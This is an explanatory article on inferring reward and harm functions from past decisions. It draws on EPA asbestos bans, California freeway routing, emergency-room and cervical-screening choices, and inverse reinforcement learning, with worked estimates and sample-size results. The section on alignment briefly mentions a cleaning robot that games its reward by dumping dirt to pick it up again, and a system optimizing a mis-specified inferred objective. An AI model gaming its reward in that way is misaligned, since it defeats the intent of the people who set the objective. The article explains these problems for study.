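# Inferring reward and harm functions from past expert and regulatory decisions

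## What is inferred, and from what

Inferring a reward or harm function from past decisions means working backwards from what an expert or public agency chose to the values under which those choices make sense. Regulators ban some chemicals and leave others on sale, and doctors operate on some patients and wait with others. Few of them state how many dollars they would spend to prevent one case of cancer, or how many needless operations they would accept to catch one more tumour. But each decision trades one such thing against another, so a long series of decisions narrows the range of possible exchange rates. Economists began to study government bodies this way in the 1960s. Computer scientists took up a closely related problem around 2000, when they wanted to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what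 people intend, are now interested in the problem too.

### Decision analysis in reverse

Ordinary decision analysis starts from values and facts and ends with a decision. If an analyst knows what a ban would cost, how many cancers it would prevent and how much preventing one cancer is worth, the rest is arithmetic. In the inverse problem the analyst has the facts and the decision, and looks for the values. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, give the general form. In the forward problem, an analyst takes parameters $\theta$, which here stand for the values, and finds the option $x$ with the lowest cost $f(x,\theta)$ among the available options $X$. In the inverse problem, the analyst observes a decision $\hat{x}$ and looks for every $\theta$ that would have made it the best one:

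$$\{\theta : \hat{x} \in \arg\min_{x \in X} f(x,\theta)\}$$

The answer is a set, and it may hold one value, many or none.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers being better. A drug agency's might add points for every patient cured and subtract points for every patient injured. A *harm function* scores how bad each outcome is. It is a reward function with the sign reversed, though it often covers only the bad effects. For example, it might count the cancers a solvent causes but not the solvent's usefulness to factories. The *decision record* is the set of past decisions, along with the options and information available at the time. For a new drug, it consists of the ruling, the trial results the reviewers had, and the alternatives they could have chosen, such as approval with a warning label.

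Decisions depend on more than values, so the analyst also needs a *choice model*, which is an assumed link from values to decisions, including how often and in what way the decision-maker errs. A very simple choice model for pollution control assumes that the agency bans a substance whenever the harm prevented outweighs the cost, and never makes mistakes. An *implied value* is the rate of exchange, such as dollars per cancer case avoided, that would make the recorded decisions sensible.

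Suppose a regulator that never errs banned one solvent at a cost of $50 million, preventing ten cancers. It left another on sale because a ban would have cost $80 million and also prevented ten. Let $v$ be the value of preventing one cancer, in millions of dollars. The first ruling makes sense only if $10v \geq 50$, and the second only if $10v \leq 80$. We can therefore infer only that the regulator values preventing one cancer at between $5 million and $8 million.

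If the regulator also left a glue on sale, although a ban would have prevented the same ten cancers for only $20 million, then $v \leq 2$ and no single value fits all three rulings. The regulator may have made a mistake, doubted the cancer estimate, or cared about something the harm function leaves out. Chan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of methods by how they handle such conflicts. Classical methods require values that make every decision optimal. Data-driven methods accept an imperfect fit and look for the values that come closest, which suits records with noisy measurements or inconsistent behaviour. What counts as closest depends on the choice model, so that assumption considerably affects the inferred values in any real application.

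### Decisions that unfold over time

Each solvent ruling can be judged by its own costs and benefits alone. But when a doctor adjusts a dose every week, or an agency renews a permit every year, each decision changes the situation for the next one. Such problems are usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call by far the most popular model for the purpose.

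For example, an agency might regulate a factory beside a lake. The *states* are the conditions the world can be in, here "clear" and "murky". The *actions* available to the agency each year are keeping the factory's permit as it is and tightening it. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the present state and the action. Under the old permit, a clear lake might have a 30% chance of turning murky within the year, and under the tighter one a 5% chance. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) The *discount factor*, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten years off counts for about a third as much as the same reward today. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

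With a reward function $R$ added, every policy has a value, which is the discounted total of the rewards that it can be expected to bring from a starting state $s_0$:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value, learning from rewards as they arrive. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the policy, or from samples of the behaviour it produced, and looks for the reward function $R$ that best explains them. Researchers often simplify the search by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. One feature might be the cost of pollution control and another the presence of murky water. Then only the weights are unknown, and the ratio of these two weights gives an implied value in dollars per year of murky water.

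The inferred harm also depends on how heavily the agency discounted the future. Suppose that the agency spent $9 million on tightening the permit this year, that a lake that turns murky stays murky forever, and that a lake that stays clear this year is safe from then on. Let each murky year, starting next year, do harm $L$. Tightening lowers the chance that the lake turns murky by 25 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent murkiness does harm of $9L$ in present terms, so the decision makes sense if $L$ is at least $4 million. With a discount factor of 0.5, the harm is only $L$ in present terms, so $L$ must be at least $36 million. An analyst who assumes one of these discount factors when the agency used the other will get the minimum value of $L$ wrong by a factor of nine.

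### What the records look like

The simplest records consist of yes-or-no rulings. Bhattacharyya (1999), in *Policy Capturing Using Decision Trees*, drew 371 such rulings from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) record on pesticides. Each was a decision to cancel or continue the use of a pesticide suspected of causing cancer. The agency's 1989 asbestos rulings have the same form. Each ruling compares two options and so gives one bound on the implied value, as the solvents did. Real records are also incomplete. Bhattacharyya found numerical estimates of a pesticide's benefits in only 52% of the cases, and 70% had no estimate of the cancer risk to the workers who mix the product. The number of cancellations is also inconsistent within the paper, which gives 159 in the text but starts from 134 in the diagram.

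A ranking carries more information than a single choice. An agency that ranks five polluted sites for clean-up makes ten pairwise comparisons, though the ranking doesn't show whether the first site is far more urgent than the second or barely so. When an agency picks one option from several, as a highway department does with routes, the analyst learns only that it preferred that option to each of the others, not how the others compare.

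In a sequence of actions, the expert chooses a whole course of conduct. IRL has mostly worked with records of such sequences, such as drivers merging onto a freeway or taxi drivers finding their way through a city. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. A sequence can be very informative because it shows what the expert gives up now for something later. To interpret it, though, the analyst must know or estimate what would have happened under the other actions, and hospital files and permit archives seldom contain that information.

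### Two lines of descent

The economic work goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases. If someone buys bundle *a* when bundle *b* was also affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for *a*. *Revealed preference* now means any preference inferred from what people chose rather than what they say they prefer. Samuelson's consumers chose quantities under a budget, but a government agency usually chooses among a few distinct alternatives, and economists had no ready tool for analyzing that kind of choice.

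The multinomial logit model, now standard in economics, began with a graduate student's research problem. In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls that in 1964 the student, Phoebe Cottingham, had data on where California had routed its freeways and wanted to use them to study how institutions decide. He built her a statistical model based on the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory of choice. In the model, the attributes of the options determine the probability that the agency chooses each one, so it may not choose the best. McFadden then linked the model to the economic theory of choice.

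McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, set out the theory, and McFadden (1976), in a second part under the same title, reported the evidence on the California Division of Highways. He tested in what form the division weighed benefits and costs, how it implicitly valued indirect effects, and whether political factors influenced its choice of routes. He claimed only that the organisation behaves *as if* it were following the inferred rule, even if nobody there ever had the rule in mind.

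The second line began in artificial intelligence. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the IRL problem, partly to explain human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. A choice is necessary because the set is large and always includes the function that assigns zero to every state, under which all behaviour is equally good.

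Research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and research on revealed preference had little to do with each other for a long time. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the two similar in spirit and say that economists studying revealed preference have made little use of IRL.

### Auditing, predicting, instructing

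How good the inferred function needs to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is an audit, which aims to find out what an institution has in effect valued. For the invented regulator, "between $5 million and $8 million per cancer" is already a useful finding. A legislator could compare it with the figure implied by another agency's rulings, and might reach the same conclusion for any value in the range. The function needs to fit only the cases in the record, and the audit succeeds if it exposes a bias or a political favour.

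Predicting the next decision requires more. Suppose a third solvent comes up for review, and banning it would cost $65 million and prevent ten cancers. The regulator will ban the solvent if it values preventing a case at $7 million and leave it on sale if it values preventing a case at $6 million. The range that was narrow enough for the auditor is too wide to predict this decision. The forecaster also has to assume that the regulator's values and habits have stayed the same.

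A forecaster can sometimes predict decisions without inferring the values behind them. Bhattacharyya fitted a decision tree to the pesticide rulings, which repeatedly splits the cases by whichever variable best separates cancellations from continuations. The tree classified 94.61% of the cases correctly, while always guessing "continue" would have been right about 57% of the time, by her count. It splits on variables such as whether environmentalists had commented and who was president. One branch has a cut-off for producers' benefits at $284,000 and another at $27.5 million, but neither is a dollar value the agency placed on avoiding cancer. Such a tree may predict well while the agency, the law and the range of cases stay the same. Rolland and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of a change requires knowing the preferences themselves. Their example is a tax on financial transactions,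 where a description of how investors trade today isn't enough to predict how they would trade under the tax.

McFadden's later work on commuters is the best-known success of prediction from inferred preferences. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of all trips to work. McFadden's team used individual travellers' choices among the existing options to forecast 6.3%, and the true share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors in the inferred preferences can cancel out in a total, so an accurate forecast is weaker evidence for those preferences than it seems.

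The most demanding use is to give the inferred function to an AI system, either as an objective or as a limit on the harm its actions may cause. A forecaster applies the function to the next case, but a system that optimises it searches all the available actions for the highest score, and tends to settle on that action even if the score is wrong. Suppose a substitute chemical would prevent every cancer but kill every fish in the river. If the options in past decisions never differed in their effect on fish, the record puts no bound on what fish are worth. A function that gives fish zero weight would then fit every past ruling and score the substitute above the alternatives. Bias is also a greater problem in this use, because a system with a regulator's bias in its objective will act on it, whereas an audit can report the bias as a finding.

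Counting how often the system and the expert choose the same action does not rule this out. Arora and Doshi point out that two policies can differ in a single state and still lead to very different results, if the action in that state is crucial. They prefer to measure how much value is lost under the expert's true reward function, which is known only in constructed tests.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, so it does not apply when the expert cares about a feature the learner lacks. It also covers only the task the expert demonstrated, while much of the appeal of a reward function is that it can be applied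 to other tasks.

### Why alignment researchers took an interest

People who write objectives by hand leave things out. In a textbook example, a cleaning robot rewarded each time it picks up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and picking it up again. Arora and Doshi imagine a designer who rewards a car for matching the speed of traffic as it merges onto a freeway. A safe merge also depends on the gap to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add more terms and tune them. Even a designer who listed everything that matters would still have to weight each item. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs, which most drivers could not do even though they deal with both every day.

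Inference is attractive mainly because experts can do more than they can specify. Owain Evans and his co-author noted on the Alignment Forum that Stuart Russell in particular had proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Nobody has to stage new demonstrations either, because agencies already publish their rulings with reasons and hospitals keep charts.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a reward function from expert data separately from any system that acts on it, so that reviewers could inspect, repair and reuse it. They argue that common training methods embed safety preferences in a model's internal parameters, where people cannot read them or correct them without retraining, and that these preferences are lost when the model is replaced. They offered this as a "blue sky" proposal, and it has yet to be shown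 to work on anything like a regulator's archive. It also assumes that the experts' past choices deserve to be copied, an assumption found earlier in Chauncey Starr's argument from the risks that societies have already accepted.

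## Estimating an implied value from yes-or-no decisions

In 1989 the EPA decided, product by product, whether American industry could keep using asbestos. It banned asbestos in brake linings and roofing felt, for example, and allowed it in missile liners and sealant tape. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) inferred from these decisions that the agency was in effect willing to spend about $49 million, in 1989 dollars, to prevent one case of cancer. Their asbestos data fit on one page, so anyone can check the estimate and test it under other assumptions.

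### Assembling the record

An analyst must first define what counts as one decision. The asbestos ban was a single rule covering 27 products. For 21 of them, the EPA had estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancers it would prevent, which totaled about $530 million and 201 cases. If the EPA had been forced to accept or reject all these bans together, accepting them would show only that it valued preventing a case at $2.6 million or more. But the agency considered 39 products and left 12 of them on sale, so Van Houtven and Cropper treated each product as a separate decision. This let them use the products left on sale to set upper bounds on the value of preventing a case.

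Splitting a record this finely can also mislead. The list includes six kinds of brake lining, pad and block. If officials decided all six in one discussion, they made one judgement, and an analyst who counts it as six will claim more precision than the record supports.

The analyst then needs the options that the decision-maker rejected. The solvent ban that cost $50 million and prevented ten cancers implied a value of at least $5 million per case, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the regulator could instead have ordered better ventilation, which would have cost $10 million and prevented eight of the ten cancers. By choosing the ban, it spent another $40 million to prevent two more cases, which implies a value of at least $20 million per case. An analyst who didn't know about the ventilation option would put the minimum at a quarter of the right figure. For toxic air pollutants, Van Houtven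 and Cropper could list the standards that the EPA had costed and turned down for each source. For asbestos, they compared a ban only with no ban. If milder controls were available for some of the banned products, those bans imply a higher value than this comparison suggests.

An implied value describes the trade that officials believed they were making, so it should be calculated from their own estimates of costs and benefits, even if those were wrong. Van Houtven and Cropper therefore used the EPA's figures while disagreeing with some of them. The EPA measured the cost of each ban as the loss to producers and consumers from switching to substitutes, and it assumed that the substitutes were harmless, which the two economists doubted. It also discounted future costs at 3% a year but did not discount future cancers, although asbestos takes decades to cause them. One estimate they cite is that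 half of the cases would occur between 2025 and 2054 and another 30% after that. If every case came ten years after the ban and the EPA had discounted cases at the same 3%, the implied value would rise from $49 million to $65 million. An appeals court raised both objections when it overturned the ban. But a corrected figure describes what the EPA would really have got for the money, and it can't have guided officials who didn't make the correction.

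The EPA could not estimate both cost and cancers for eight of the 39 products, but it banned six of them, including protective clothing and floor tile. Decisions without both estimates cannot bound the implied value, so the analysis covers the remaining 31 products, of which the EPA banned 21 and left 10 unbanned. The six bans are evidence that officials did not always need a cost per cancer case to decide.

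### Looking for a cut-off

If the EPA had valued preventing a case at a fixed amount and never made mistakes, every ban it imposed would have cost less than that amount per case prevented, and every ban it declined to impose would have cost more. No single amount fits the asbestos rulings. The most expensive ban it imposed, per case, was on automatic transmission components, which would have cost $200,000 and prevented 0.0004 cases, or $500 million per case. The cheapest ban it declined to impose, on asbestos packing, would have cost $42.98 million per case. The fixed amount would therefore have to be both above $500 million and below $42.98 million, which is impossible.

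An analyst can still ask which cut-off gets the fewest rulings wrong. A cut-off makes an error when the EPA banned a product that lies above it, or spared a product that lies below it:

| Cut-off ($ million per case) | Banned products above it | Spared products below it | Errors out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 46 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 49 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 70 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
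| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 120 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Any cut-off between $44.63 million and $48.18 million produces three errors, the fewest possible, as does a narrow range around $42.9 million. But cut-offs from about $39.5 million to $61.8 million, and from $77.0 million to $115.1 million, produce at most four. Counting errors alone therefore gives an analyst little reason to prefer $49 million to $100 million.

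The size of the errors gives a much better reason. At $100 million per case, the worst error is the EPA's decision not to ban one of its two categories of beater-add gaskets (it banned the other). A ban would have cost $50 million and prevented 1.05 cases, worth $105 million at that rate, so the EPA would have passed up a gain of $54 million. At $49 million per case, the worst error is the ban on asbestos-cement shingles, which cost $11.5 million more than the cancers it prevented were worth. The other three errors at that cut-off are each less than $1 million. The errors total about $80 million at the higher cut-off and $13 million at the lower one. A value of $48.2 million per case minimizes this total.

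A *loss function* is the rule for scoring a bad fit, such as counting errors or adding up their dollar size. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that different loss functions give different estimates, and that the usual procedure of minimising a loss doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The 31 rulings illustrate both points. Counting errors leaves two separate ranges almost tied, while adding up dollars gives a single figure without showing whether $40 million or $60 million would have been nearly as good.

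Simpler summaries of the record give worse estimates of the implied value. The 21 bans cost $2.6 million per case on average, but that average is low mainly because one product, replacement drum brake linings, accounts for 136 of the 201 cases, and it would be just as low if the EPA's real limit were far higher. The most extreme ruling is no better as a guide. Van Houtven and Cropper remark that the White House budget office, which often ranked regulations by cost per life saved, could have made the EPA look bad by pointing to the ban on transmission components. That ban cost $500 million per case but only $200,000 in total.

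### A model that allows for mistakes

To get a margin of error, an analyst needs a choice model that says how likely each kind of mistake is. Van Houtven and Cropper used a *probit* model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. The model gives each product $i$ a score that rises with $M_i$, the number of cancer cases a ban would prevent, and falls with $C_i$, its cost in millions of dollars. It then adds an error term for everything the analyst can't measure, such as political considerations, and assumes that the agency bans the product if the total is above zero. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a ban is

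$$P(\text{ban}_i) = \Phi(k + aM_i + bC_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below a given score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a ban, a score of 1 means 84%, and a score of −1 means 16%.

To find the three unknown numbers $k$, $a$ and $b$, the analyst uses maximum likelihood. Any trial values give each of the 31 actual rulings a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values that make it highest. For the asbestos rulings these are $k = 0.31$, $a = 4.85$ and $b = -0.099$. The ban on asbestos-cement shingles, for example, would have cost $31.66 million and prevented 0.4111 cases, so their score is

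$$0.31 + 4.85 \times 0.4111 - 0.099 \times 31.66 \approx -0.83.$$

The model therefore gives the shingles only a 20% chance of a ban, and the EPA banned them.

The implied value is the ratio of two coefficients. Preventing one more case raises the score by 4.85, and each extra million dollars lowers it by 0.099, so preventing one case offsets about $4.85/0.099 \approx 49$ million dollars. With unrounded coefficients, Van Houtven and Cropper get $48.6 million, with a 95% confidence interval of $36.7 million to $60.6 million. Estimates based on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs were around $5 million per life, about a tenth as much.

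The coefficients can't be interpreted on their own, because the model measures everything in standard deviations of its own error. One standard deviation corresponds to $1/0.099$, or about $10 million. If officials had been half as erratic, both coefficients would have been twice as large and their ratio would have stayed the same. Partly for this reason, the past decisions give a more precise estimate of the ratio than of either coefficient. The standard error of each coefficient is nearly half the coefficient's size, while the standard error of the ratio is about an eighth of the ratio.

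The probit classifies 27 of the 31 rulings correctly, or 87%, if a probability above one half counts as predicting a ban. Predicting a ban every time would get 68% right. A plain cut-off at $49 million also makes four errors. Both methods misclassify the shingles, the asbestos packing and the spared gaskets. The cut-off's fourth error is missing the ban on transmission components, while the probit's is predicting a ban on acetylene cylinders, which were not banned.

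The difference comes from the constant $k$. Setting the score to zero shows that the model expects a ban whenever

$$C_i < 48.6\,M_i + 3.1.$$

The model's constant makes a ban that costs under about $3.1 million more likely than not, even if it prevents no cancers. Bans on the transmission components and the acetylene cylinders would each have cost $200,000 or less and prevented almost no cancers, so the model gives each about a 62% chance of a ban. The EPA banned the components but not the cylinders. It's doubtful that the constant reflects how the EPA made decisions, since its standard error is larger than the constant itself and Van Houtven and Cropper's original decision rule had no such term. But as long as the model includes it, $48.6 million is the rate at which the EPA traded additional cancers against additional dollars, not exactly a limit on the cost per case. The distinction makes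 little difference for asbestos-cement pipe, at $179 million, but determines the prediction for acetylene cylinders, at $80,000.

The form of the error matters more. The probit assumes that officials' errors, in dollars, are as large for a trivial product as for an enormous one. By that measure the ban on transmission components was hardly a mistake, since it lost $180,000 when errors of $10 million were normal. Errors could instead grow in proportion to the stakes, so that paying ten times too much is equally bad at any scale. Van Houtven and Cropper did not report such a version, but it is easy to fit to their table. In a logit model (a close relative of the probit) where the chance of a ban depends on the logarithm of the cost per case, the point of even odds is about $77 million, with a 95% interval of roughly $30 million to $200 million. The 31 rulings are about 13 times as probable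 under the original model, although it also has one more coefficient to adjust. But the narrow interval around $48.6 million holds only if errors are about the same size in dollars for every product, and 31 rulings are too few to be confident of that.

The same method can test whether an agency values preventing some people's cancers more than others'. Van Houtven and Cropper split the cancer cases into those from exposure at work and those from exposure elsewhere, and gave each kind its own coefficient. The implied values were $71 million for a worker's case and $34 million for anyone else's. But products that endanger workers tend to endanger other people as well, so the two effects are hard to separate. The 95% intervals overlap widely, running from $13 million to $129 million for workers and from $7 million to $62 million for everyone else. The split also doesn't improve the fit enough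 to reject a single value for everyone at the 5% level.

### More than two options

For choices among several options, such as the California highway department's choice of freeway routes, McFadden's multinomial logit model gives every option $i$ a score $V_i$ based on its measured costs and benefits, and sets the probability of choosing it at

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

If three routes score 2, 1 and 0, the department picks them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The denominator sums over all the options, so the analyst has to know which ones the agency rejected. The implied value is again a ratio of coefficients. With only two options, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model, which usually gives much the same ratio as a probit.

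McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he got his probabilities by thinking about a population of people with different tastes. As the cost of one option rises, more people switch to another, so the cost determines what share of people choose each. When the same formula is applied to a single agency, the probabilities have to represent considerations the analyst couldn't observe, changes of staff or mood, or error. But an agency's unobserved considerations may well be systematic. If the EPA were always more lenient toward products with military uses, for instance, the error term would not be random, and adding more rulings would not average it out.

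### Weighing two kinds of mistake

In the asbestos record, each option had an estimated cost and benefit, but doctors often have to choose when the right action depends on a fact they don't yet know. For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency room with chest pain, the doctor must decide whether to treat for a heart attack. The doctor might miss a real heart attack or treat someone who isn't having one. *Inverse decision theory* uses the doctor's decisions to infer how bad the doctor considers one mistake relative to the other.

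Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, gave the method its first statistical analysis, and the emergency room is their running example. They start with a cost for each combination of decision and fact. With invented numbers, the costs might be:

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not treat | 0 | 30 |
| Doctor treats | 2 | 12 |

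A heart attack is bad even with treatment, so the bottom right cell isn't zero, but only two differences affect the decision. Treating a healthy patient is 2 points worse than leaving them alone, and failing to treat a sick one is 18 points worse than treating them. A miss is therefore nine times as bad as a false alarm. Adding 1,000 to both numbers in the right-hand column wouldn't change any decision, because the doctor can't change whether the patient is having a heart attack.

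Let $q$ be the probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor knows. Treating is at least as good as not treating if the expected harm of a false alarm is no greater than the expected harm of a miss, that is, if $(1-q) \times 2 \leq q \times 18$. This holds when $q$ is at least 0.1. In general, write $C_{10}$ for the cost of treating a healthy patient, $C_{01}$ for the cost of not treating a sick one, and $C_{00}$ and $C_{11}$ for the costs of the two correct decisions. The doctor should treat when $q \geq c$, where

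$$c = \frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{(C_{10}-C_{00})+(C_{01}-C_{11})}.$$

Laidlaw and Russell prove that, if a correct decision is always better than a mistake, any set of four costs has the same effect on decisions as a cost of $c$ for a false alarm, $1-c$ for a miss and nothing for a correct decision. The analyst therefore has only one number to find, but cannot recover the four costs separately from any amount of this kind of data, even though an auditor usually wants to know their relative sizes.

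The analyst finds $c$ by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treated a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack and sent home another with an 8% chance, $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The doctor therefore judges a miss to be between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that the doctor never errs and that the analyst knows each patient's probability, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice.

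The method came from cervical screening, where statisticians knew how well the tests worked but had no agreed measure of how bad a missed lesion or a needless operation was. The standard procedure was a Pap smear, then an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument (colposcopy), then a biopsy, with each step taken only if the previous one was positive. In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assumed that this procedure was optimal. They used published studies and a sample of 624 women to work out what financial costs and harms to patients would make it so. Treating straight after a positive colposcopy is better when the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy, so anyone who defends the biopsy must think the loss is at least that large. They also calculated that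 this loss had to be at least 0.0862 times the net benefit of treating a diseased woman. In the terms used above, a miss is at most 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and $c$ is at least 0.079.

All these bounds depend on standard care having been optimal, which the same research group later came to doubt. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence in favour of the standard procedure. A year later Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, concluded that the procedure was probably not optimal, and that giving a biopsy to every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better. They distinguished two uses of the method. Experts with good reason to trust a decision rule can infer the costs behind it. Otherwise, they can calculate what costs would justify the rule and ask whether any reasonable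 person would assign them. An auditor could use the method in the second way to examine a regulator's decisions without assuming that they were right.

### How many decisions are enough

The analyst wants to estimate $c$ to within a small error $\varepsilon$. If the doctor never errs, the analyst needs one patient whose probability is just above $c$ and one whose probability is just below, both within $\varepsilon$ of it. The doctor treats the first, so the estimate can't be higher than $c + \varepsilon$, and sends the second home, so it can't be lower than $c - \varepsilon$. Patients with probabilities further from $c$ then add no information about it.

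The number of records needed therefore depends on how common such patients are. Let $p_c$ be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a randomly chosen patient has at least a $p_c\varepsilon$ chance of falling in the narrow band above $c$, and the same chance of falling in the band below. The probability that $m$ patients all miss a given band is at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-p_c\varepsilon m}$. Since there are two bands, the chance of failure is at most twice that. To keep it below $\delta$, the analyst needs

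$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, which is Laidlaw and Russell's first main result. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 185 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, the analyst needs 1,845.

They also prove that no method could do much better. Any method will fail on some problems unless it has at least $\ln(1/2\delta)/(8p_c\varepsilon)$ decisions, about 14 in the evenly spread example. The gap between 14 and 185 is large for a hospital that has to collect the records, but both figures grow in proportion to $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, so halving the margin of error takes twice as many decisions. That is an unusually small increase, and it depends on the assumption that the doctor never errs, which makes the threshold sharp. When decisions contain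 random errors, as in the probit model, halving the margin takes about four times as many.

In the extreme case, every decision is obvious. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, whether they cared most about public health or about individual freedom, so the decision doesn't show which they value more. If every traveller has either a 0% or a 100% chance of being infected, all values of $c$ between 0 and 1 predict the same decisions. Then, for any estimation method and any $\varepsilon$ below a quarter, there is some value of $c$ that the method will miss by $\varepsilon$ or more at least half the time, however many decisions it uses. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is far more informative, because reasonable officials could disagree about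 what to do.

The asbestos record has the same weakness in a milder form. Banning replacement drum brake linings would have cost $100,000 per cancer case and banning asbestos diaphragms more than $10 billion, so almost any value per case would have led to the same two rulings. An agency that never erred would have made 17 of the 31 rulings the same way at any value from $7 million to $2.6 billion per case. Only six products have costs per case near the estimate, between $39 million and $62 million. A few dozen more rulings on products near $50 million per case would narrow the range considerably, whereas even a thousand more on products like brake linings would hardly narrow it.

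Because obvious cases are so common, an analyst can predict most decisions correctly and still estimate the threshold badly. Suppose a doctor's true threshold is 0.1, and only one patient in a thousand has a probability of a heart attack between 0.1 and 0.3. An analyst who put the threshold at 0.3 would predict 99.9% of the doctor's decisions correctly, but would conclude that the doctor thinks a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm, when the doctor thinks it is nine times as bad. The analyst would mispredict many more decisions if the doctor moved to a hospital with many borderline patients. For this reason, Laidlaw and Russell measure success by the error in $c$ rather than the share of decisions predicted correctly.

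The shortage of borderline cases is worse when the analyst compares groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating $c$ separately for patients with and without insurance, since a doctor with a higher threshold for uninsured patients is treating their missed heart attacks as less serious. Each group then needs enough borderline patients. If only one patient in ten is uninsured, a hospital with evenly spread cases would need about 1,850 records instead of 185 to expect to estimate the threshold for uninsured patients to within 0.02.

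## Recovering a reward function from sequences of decisions

Unlike the asbestos bans, some decisions make sense only because of what the decision-maker expects to do next. Suppose a regulator suspects that a drug damages the heart, but leaves it on sale for one more year while a study runs. Let $b$ be the drug's benefit in a year and $h$ the expected harm of the extra year, in the same units. If we treat this as a one-off choice, leaving the drug on sale is worth $b-h$ and withdrawing it is worth 0, so we would infer from the regulator's decision that $h \leq b$.

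But the extra year also gave the regulator a chance to keep a good drug. Suppose the study has an even chance of clearing it. A cleared drug does no harm and stays on sale for good, and otherwise the regulator withdraws it. Suppose too that the study follows patients who take the drug, so that withdrawing it now would end the study and the drug would never return. As with the murky lake, a discount factor of 0.9 makes a benefit of $b$ every year from next year on worth $9b$ today. Waiting is therefore worth

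$$b - h + 0.5 \times 9b = 5.5b - h,$$

and the decision implies only that $h \leq 5.5b$.

If a year's benefit is worth $20 million and the extra year will injure 100 patients, the one-off reading implies that the regulator puts the cost of an injury at $200,000 or less. The sequential reading allows anything up to $1.1 million. This larger bound depends on facts the analyst has to find out. If the study has only a 10% chance of clearing the drug, the bound falls to $1.9b$, or $380,000 per injury. If the study could go on without sales, and the regulator could bring a cleared drug back, then withdrawing at once would be worth $4.5b$ and waiting would again imply $h \leq b$.

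Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to order another test. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) models a decision-maker who weighs being wrong, running out of time, and the cost of gathering evidence. Suppose a doctor orders a scan that cuts the chance of a misdiagnosis from 30% to 10%, then declines a biopsy that would cut it to 4%, and each test costs $c$. Ordering the scan implies that the doctor values avoiding a misdiagnosis at $c/0.2 = 5c$ or more, and declining the biopsy implies a value of at most $c/0.06 \approx 17c$. If the patient might deteriorate while waiting for the biopsy, the upper bound no longer holds, because the doctor may have skipped the biopsy to avoid the delay. The model lets the risk from delay vary with both the test and the disease.

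### Inequalities from the actions not taken

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same comparison in every state. If the expert follows a policy $\pi$, the value of taking some action $a$ once in state $s$ and then going back to the policy is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

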